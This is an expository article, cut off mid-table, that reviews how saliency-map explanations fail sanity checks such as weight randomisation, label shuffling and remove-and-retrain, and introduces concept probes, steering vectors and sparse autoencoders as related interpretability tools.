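# What the Failures of Saliency Maps Predict for Steering Vectors, Concept Probes and Sparse-Autoencoder Features

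## What are saliency maps, steering vectors, concept probes and sparse-autoencoder features?

A saliency map is a picture computed from a neural network that marks which parts of an input mattered to the network's output. If a network classifies a photograph as a gazelle, the map is an image of the same shape whose bright pixels mark the important pixels in the photograph. Saliency maps became a common way to explain image classifiers in the mid-2010s. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found that many of them fail in ways that are hard to see by looking at the map.

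Steering vectors, concept probes and sparse autoencoders are newer than saliency maps, and researchers now apply them mainly to large language models. They work on the numbers inside a network rather than on its input. A probe reads a concept from those numbers, a steering vector changes them, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into parts. People use these tools to study whether a model is honest or likely to cause harm, so it matters whether they share the weaknesses of saliency maps.

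### Networks, activations and gradients

A neural network is a function that consists of simple layers. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one or more numbers. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network with m layers computes

f(x) = Wₘ φ(Wₘ₋₁ φ(… φ(W₁x + b₁) …) + bₘ₋₁) + bₘ

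Each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of biases, and training sets the values of both. The function φ is a simple non-linear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input, and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The last layer of an image classifier produces one score per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

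Language models work the same way, but they also split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one activation vector for each token. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the stream's final state. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, this vector has 1,600 entries.

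The gradient of f at x is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each element of the input. Each derivative gives how fast the output changes as that element alone increases. Software computes them all in a single pass from output back to input, called backpropagation. Training uses the same procedure to find derivatives with respect to the weights, whereas a saliency map uses derivatives with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed.

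### Six ways to compute a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the gradient map for deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights of that function. If S is the score of the class in question, the map is

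gradient: ∂S/∂x

To draw it, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value at each pixel, and for colour images the largest of the three colour channels.

A common variant multiplies each derivative by the value of the input element:

gradient times input: x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, read the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

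Gradient maps and gradient times input can rank the same input elements differently. Take f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4, where the output is 3 − 4 = −1. The partial derivatives are 3 and −1, so the gradient map is (3, −1), here and at every other point. Gradient times input gives (3 × 1, −1 × 4) = (3, −4). By size, the gradient ranks x₁ first and the product ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while the product measures each element's share of the output, which is why 3 and −4 add up to −1. The product also reflects the pattern of the input. A pixel with the value zero scores zero whatever the weights are, so if black has the value zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues pointed out in *SmoothGrad* (2017).

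Both methods depend on the slope at a single point, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to x. Their remedy was to choose a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

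integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For 3x₁ − x₂ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give (3, −4) again, because the slope never changes. (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, print half the correct value for a linear model. That must be a slip, since the scores would then account for only half of the output.)

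SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint, that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so they averaged the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad: (1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ)

Here M is any of the maps above and each gₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. They recommended noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

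Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if that unit was active on the way forward. The guided version also blocks every negative signal on the way back. If R is the signal arriving at a unit from above and a is the unit's activation,

guided backpropagation: pass R on if R > 0 and a > 0; otherwise pass on 0

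The pictures are sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

GradCAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues presented in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer of an image network. The activation of such a layer is a stack of small grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which responds to some pattern at each place in the image. GradCAM averages the gradient over the Z cells of each grid to get one weight per grid, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

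GradCAM: ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), with wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in some well-known networks. Guided GradCAM enlarges it and multiplies it by the guided-backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

A network's output doesn't determine which of these maps is right. Wang and colleagues point out that an input with d elements needs d importance scores, but the prediction is a single number. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to narrow the choice with axioms such as completeness, but acknowledged that some freedom remains. For example, for the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik value, a method from economics that also satisfies completeness, gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective".

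### Concept probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a tool for measuring what a layer contains. They ran inputs through a finished network, recorded the activation h at some layer, and trained a separate linear classifier to predict a label from h alone:

probe: softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe reduces to one direction w and a threshold. It computes w·h + b, and the output is yes when the result is positive. Training the probe changes only its own W and b. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. Their first experiments used the network's own classes as labels, but they noted that any label would do, which is how linear probes came to be used for concepts. A concept probe's accuracy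 on fresh examples measures how well a flat boundary in activation space separates cases that have the concept from those that don't.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used the boundary to explain a model's predictions. A user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", Kim and colleagues computed how fast the zebra score rises as the activation moves along the CAV. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which the zebra score rises.

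### Steering vectors

Unlike a probe, a steering vector changes what the model does. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave a language model two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then added the difference to the activations of an unrelated prompt while the model was running, which shifted the generated text towards love. The method requires no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Earlier work had searched for such vectors by gradient descent, and the idea that a difference between two vectors can represent a meaning is older still, dating back to word-vector arithmetic.

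A vector from one pair of prompts carries the accidents of those two prompts. Rimsky and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs and added the result at every token after the prompt. With n pairs, where xᵢ⁺ shows the trait and xᵢ⁻ does not, the method is

steering vector: v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

steered activation: h′ = h + αv

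The strength α sets how far v moves the activation, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. Some researchers first rescale v to length one, so values of α from different papers are not directly comparable. The user also has to choose the layer where the vector is added. Steering adds the same vector for every input, however much of the trait the activation already contains, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as one of the method's major limitations.

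Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the wider field its name in *Representation Engineering*. Inspired by cognitive neuroscience, they called their approach top-down because the researcher starts with a high-level concept, such as honesty, and looks for the activation pattern across a whole layer that goes with it. Representation engineering in the narrow sense means this approach, but the term can also cover any reading or editing of a model through directions in its activations, including sparse-autoencoder features.

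### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came out of a different research programme, mechanistic interpretability, which works from the bottom up to break a network into components that each do one thing. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis offers a possible explanation: a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. Each activation would then be a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the task is to recover that list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Huben and colleagues (2024) with the pioneering work on small transformers.

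An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of a large one. For an activation x it computes

encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The vector z has many more entries than x, commonly 16 to 64 times as many. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, an expansion of 32 times gives 73,728 entries. Each entry is a latent. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

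loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activity, with λ setting its weight. Without the penalty the problem would be trivial: two latents for each entry of x, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, would copy everything perfectly and explain nothing. Several later designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly.

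Probes and steering vectors start from a concept that the researcher has chosen and illustrated with examples. An SAE is trained without labels, so its latents have no names when training ends. Usually a language model writes a description of each latent from passages where the latent is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model, given only that description, predicts where the latent is active. People call a latent a feature when they take it to stand for a concept, but how well the SAE reconstructs activations doesn't show whether they are right.

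### Three ways to fail

Work on saliency maps exposed three kinds of failure. An explanation is model-independent if it stays much the same when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. It is input-insensitive if it does not respond when the evidence linking input to output changes: the labels in the training data, the class the user asks about, or a cue an experimenter has planted. It is manipulable if someone can change it greatly without changing the model's output.

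In the first two failures, a method's output stays the same when it should change, and the last is the reverse. Whether a failure matters depends on what the method is used for. Adebayo and colleagues, who designed randomisation tests for the first two, compare some saliency maps to an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a photograph without using a model. That is fine for finding outlines, but it would disqualify a method that claims to explain why a model gave its answer.

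### Null models and random directions

All of these tools return a result for any input. Any two sets of prompts have a difference in means, and Kim and colleagues warned that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a CAV. A result therefore means little until it is compared with what the same procedure yields on a null model, a case where there is nothing to find. Examples include a network with random weights, shuffled labels and a steering vector that points in a random direction. If the null model scores as well as the real case, the score is not evidence for the claim. The opposite check is a positive control, a case where the effect is certainly present, which shows whether the test is strong enough to detect it.

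Comparing directions calls for a measure of how far two vectors point the same way. The usual one is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. If we rotate the coordinate system so that u lies along the first axis, and scale v to length one, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and because v is random, no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages 0, and its typical size is 1/√d. In two dimensions, this is 0.71. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL, it is 1/40,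 or 0.025, and about 95% of random directions lie within three degrees of a right angle to any given vector. For Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, the formula gives 0.014, and *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured 0.014.

The same geometry makes superposition possible, because a 1,600-dimensional space can hold far more than 1,600 directions that barely overlap. It also makes a cosine of 0.3 between two steering vectors in GPT-2-XL about twelve times the typical chance value. But that chance value assumes directions spread evenly over the whole space, and a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If two vectors both lie in the same eight-dimensional subspace, their typical chance cosine is 1/√8, or about 0.35, so a cosine of 0.3 is not evidence that they share a concept.

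## Which saliency maps stayed the same when the model was randomised?

Adebayo and colleagues tested which saliency maps do not depend on the model by comparing maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks with random weights. This parameter randomisation test is now a standard tool. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity to the model.

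### The test and its results

Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the map after each step until every layer was random. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

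They mainly used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomised it in 17 steps, one block of layers per step. They also used much smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. A network with two convolutional layers reached 99.2% accuracy on new digits, and one with only fully connected layers reached 98.7%.

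Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare the maps before and after randomisation. Two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. One version kept the signs of the scores and the other used absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. To find out what unrelated maps score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

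Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps showed no change on any of the networks, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For an Inception v4 model that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided-backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a copy with completely random weights. Gradient and GradCAM maps did change when the weights were randomised, but the GradCAM result depends on the measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, GradCAM maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did.

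Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. The maps also kept much of their similarity to the originals as measured by SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation on absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

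### Why the outline of the bird survived

Gradient times input gives pixel i the score xᵢgᵢ, where g is the gradient. Randomising the network changes g and leaves x alone. On a logarithmic scale the size of the score is a sum:

log|xᵢgᵢ| = log|xᵢ| + log|gᵢ|

The first term is the same for the trained network and the random one, so the two maps share a component that doesn't depend on the weights. But the signs of their scores match only half the time, because a random gradient is as likely to be positive as negative.

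Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 0, 0, 5 and 5, and two unrelated networks have the gradients (2, −3, 1, −2) and (−1, 4, −2, −1). Multiplying each gradient by the pixel values gives (0, 0, 5, −10) and (0, 0, −10, −5). In absolute value, both maps are black at the first two pixels and bright at the other two. The signs differ at the third pixel and match at the fourth.

Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying a fixed image by random vectors in place of gradients, and found that the structure of the image dominates the product. The effect is strongest for images like MNIST digits, where most of the background is exactly zero. Integrated gradients contain the factor x − x′, the difference between the input and the baseline, so they have the same problem.

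If the factor is to blame, removing it should make the maps change more when the model is randomised. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients on an Inception model with and without the factor. Without it, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation was roughly half as high, and the maps looked random from the third randomisation step on.

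Kokhlikyan and colleagues then repeated the test on text, with a BERT language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Both versions changed, with a median cosine similarity close to zero between the original and randomised explanations. They offer two reasons. A token's vector has no visible pattern comparable to the outline of a bird, and a token's score is the sum of all the entries in its vector, so positive and negative terms cancel. They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights on text than on images. Some of that difference may come from the choice of measure, because cosine similarity takes signs into account. On images, their signed rank correlation also dropped to about zero at the first step, with or without the factor.

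### How a convolution turns a gradient into an edge detector

Edges can also appear in a map that contains no copy of the input. Adebayo and colleagues showed how with a network small enough to solve by hand. A single 3 × 3 filter w slides over a grey image x, a ReLU removes the negative responses, and the output is the sum of the rest:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 where it is negative. The gradient at a pixel is then

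∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

The gradient in this formula depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are on, not directly on the pixel's own brightness. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and can change only where the image changes.

A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the brightness be 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, continuing the same way on both sides, and let the filter compute twice the left neighbour plus the pixel itself minus twice the right neighbour. Far from the edge the responses are 1 on the dark side and 4 on the bright side, so those units are on. At the two pixels that touch the edge the responses are −5 and −2, so those units are off. The gradient over the six pixels comes to

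1, −1, −2, 2, 3, 1

Both flat areas score 1, although one is four times as bright as the other, and only the pixels near the edge stand out. A filter with the unrelated weights −1, −1 and 1 gives 0, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, which marks the same edge. Neither filter has learned anything. (Some filters miss the edge: if all the weights are positive, every unit is on and the map is flat.)

The plain gradient passed the test on deep networks, although this example seems to imply that it should fail. The difference comes from the signs of the signals passed back from later layers. In the small network, every unit enters the output with a weight of +1, so all the signals reaching the filter are positive. In a deep random network, about half of them are negative, and the resulting noise hides the edges. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signals, so the edges stay visible, as they do in the small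 network.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation draws for a random network with one convolutional layer and a fully connected layer on top. Take a small patch y of the image. A unit with filter w is on for this patch if w·y > 0. Random filters point in all directions, and the units that are on belong to the half that point towards y. When these filters are averaged, their sideways parts cancel, and what remains points along y itself. With c the standard deviation of the weights, and with filters that are off counted as zero,

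average of w over random filters = (c/√2π) · y/‖y‖

Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters, each multiplied by the signal from the layer above. It lets only positive signals through, so the sum still points along the image patch y, and the matching patch of the map becomes a copy of y. The overlapping copies add up to approximately the whole image, whichever class the user selects. For the plain gradient, the signals have both signs and average to zero, and Nie and colleagues proved that the result is approximately Gaussian noise.

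The proof assumes that there are many filters and that all patches have the same length ‖y‖. Real patches differ in length, and the formula brings them all to the same strength, so the copy should keep the shapes in the image but lose some of the differences in contrast.

In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat under guided backpropagation and only noise under the plain gradient. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise under both. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The convolutional network needs few filters because each one is applied to small patches of the image, and a modest number of random filters covers the possible directions of a small patch.

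Training does change these maps somewhat, so Adebayo and colleagues' description of "no change" is slightly too strong. In a VGG-16 image classifier with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the whole photograph. In the trained VGG-16, it left out much of the background, because trained filters don't respond to some patches. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They found that the output of a simple edge detector looked similar but kept more of the background.

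To locate the source of the change, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. The picture lost more background as they added trained convolutional layers. Once all of those were trained, training the final dense layers, which turn the features into class scores, barely changed it. In another experiment, they made a change to a photograph of a panda that was too small to see but led VGG-16 to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided-backpropagation map hardly changed.

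### Other rules that lose the last layers

Guided backpropagation is one of many methods that modify the backward pass. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a range of these methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. The methods included deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, PatternAttribution and common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Every method except DeepLIFT produced maps that were independent of the later layers' parameters.

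Several of these methods pass only positive scores backwards. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix Z with no negative entries, and the whole map is a product of such matrices applied to a vector v from the output:

map = Z₁Z₂…Zₙ v

Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions a long product of this kind approaches a rank-one matrix, cγᵀ. Multiplying that matrix by any vector v gives c(γᵀv), which is a multiple of c. The choice of v can therefore change the strength of the map but not its pattern, and users remove differences in strength when they rescale maps before looking at them.

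The convergence can be fast. If every layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). The vector (0, 1) becomes (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). The two vectors start at right angles, and after three layers their cosine similarity is 0.997.

DeepLIFT doesn't converge because its rule lets positive and negative scores influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, it did converge. The simplest form of LRP doesn't converge either, since for networks of ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling it equals gradient times input. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU in its backward pass, so that pass isn't a plain matrix product. Sixt and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues on its failure.

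### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

The test assumes that a trained and a random network should have different maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that the correct maps may sometimes be alike. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background, so the trained network uses the digit and a random network has nothing else to respond to. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show a single object in the middle. The task is a causal confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the researcher uses for the comparison.

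Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where they knew the right answer and a random network would not find it:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half digits.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. It was right about 77% of the time.

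On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the random network's map covered both pictures, while the trained network's covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well, so the test gave no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

Yona and Greenfeld present this evidence as example maps, without similarity scores, but it fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Trained convolutional layers determine which patches reach the map, and a network trained to identify the espresso can learn filters that remove the baboon. The experiment doesn't show whether the map depends on the last layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared the trained network with a completely random one. The finding that guided backpropagation maps barely depend on the final layers therefore still stands.

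The outcome also depends on the architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored the change in the maps by eye on 15 detections. For the newest detector, EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both scored 7. For the oldest design, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients 5. The scoring is subjective and the sample is small, but the large difference for guided backpropagation has a mechanical explanation. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation blocks nothing and reduces to the ordinary gradient.

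### Noise passes, and top-down randomisation leaves much intact

A low similarity score is supposed to mean that a map depends on the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that it can also mean that the map is noisy. SSIM is a product of two factors, and one of them is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and SSIM is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and output new random numbers each time would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, which may explain some of their success in the test.

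Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much of the gap between methods comes from noise. They averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps from the original and randomised models. The similarity scores of the gradient methods rose strongly, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

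Another weakness of cascading randomisation is that it starts at the output, so the lowest layers keep their trained weights until the last step. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the output can't depend on the grass, and a correct map should leave it dark before and after the layers above are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay important under randomisation. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, when the strong group's total contribution to the unit is positive, the weak group's total matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

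Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. An accurate map of such a network should therefore stay similar too, so a method could do better on the test only by becoming less accurate. The order of randomisation can also change the score a lot. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains why two images are close together in a network's internal space. At one layer, the rank correlation was 0.92 when only that layer was shuffled, 0.02 when shuffling ran from the top down, and −0.18 when it ran from the bottom up.

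Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image one after another and recorded how fast the class score fell. If a map highlights what matters, the class score should fall quickly. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test. This doesn't settle which order is right, because blurred images are unlike the training images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Blurring also destroys edges, so a map that marks edges may have an advantage whether or not it reflects the model.

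Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test by dropping the comparison of maps altogether. Their efficient version measures the complexity ξ of a map, the entropy of its distribution of scores, before and after randomising the whole network:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A higher score is better, on the assumption that a random network should have a more disorderly map. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), for example, applies this version to the classification of satellite and aerial images. It ranks guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad.

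That ranking may be unreliable. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces a partial picture of the input photograph when the network is trained and the full photograph when it is random. The full photograph may well have higher entropy, in which case the method would score well for copying its input. Purely random maps also didn't always come last in the new ranking. Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the original test and both of their repairs on a scale where 1 is perfect, and all three scored between 0.52 and 0.74.

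Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, every method Hedström and colleagues tried passes, including guided backpropagation, because each method's maps changed to some degree when they randomised the whole network. Failures are more informative when they concern particular layers. A guided-backpropagation map barely changes when the last layers are randomised, so it can't explain how those layers choose between an espresso and a baboon, though it may still show which parts of a photograph get through the early layers. Passing rules out much less, because a map of random numbers would pass too.

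## Did saliency maps respond to the labels and the evidence?

Randomising a network's weights shows whether a map depends on the network at all, but not whether it reflects the evidence behind a prediction. Researchers have looked for maps that don't respond to the input by shuffling the training labels, generating maps for different classes, and removing evidence from the images or adding it.

### Networks trained on shuffled labels

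In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran a data randomisation test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until the networks gave the assigned label for more than 95% of those images. The networks could only do this by memorising, and they did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

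Unlike a network with random weights, a network trained on shuffled labels has learned something. It lacks only the true relationship between images and labels, so a method that explains this relationship should give a different map for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare a method that fails this test to an explanation of CT scans that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

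Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. The maps from guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients also changed, but they still traced the digit. For a 0, guided backpropagation gave positive scores to most of the digit even when the labels were random. In gradient times input and integrated gradients, it was mainly the signs that changed. The pixel values in both formulas again preserved the shape. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. (Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in the 2018 code for guided backpropagation, which kept its maps identical when the early layers were randomised. It is unclear whether the bug affected the label test.)

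A map that shows the digit may still be correct for a network that has memorised MNIST images, because the network has to tell the images apart and they differ only in the digit. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the parameter test, that the correct maps may look alike, therefore applies to the label test too. But the label test shows that a person can't tell from the digit's outline in a map whether the network has learned to recognise digits.

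### Maps that look the same for every class

A user can compute a saliency map for any class score, not only the highest. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should mark the cat and the map for "dog" the dog. Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes only positive scores backwards. After they scaled the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1, the two differed by only 0.0004.

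They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods whose backward pass converges to a single pattern, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. A map that is identical for all classes can't explain why the network chose one of them. However, a good method need not have an SSIM of zero, because a network may use the same pixels as evidence for one class and against another.

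Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because images in the standard datasets usually contain one kind of object, and a map that marks the only object in a photograph looks right whichever class it is for. Some researchers did notice. One proposed remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This brings out the small difference that remains, but the backward pass still converges. Sixt and colleagues add that class-insensitivity may be harmless in some applications, such as brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local features are enough to predict the disease and the scan contains no conflicting evidence.

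### Removing pixels and retraining

Tests that blur or delete the highest-ranked pixels, like the one Binder and colleagues used, produce images unlike the training images, and this alone can ruin a network's accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.5%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the useful information.

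Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore includes retraining:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method, percentage and dataset. A good ranking removes the most informative pixels first, so it should lower accuracy faster than a random ranking. They also included a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies on ImageNet and on Food 101, a set of food photographs, were:

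| Ranking used to remove pixels | ImageNet (%) | Food 101 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 |

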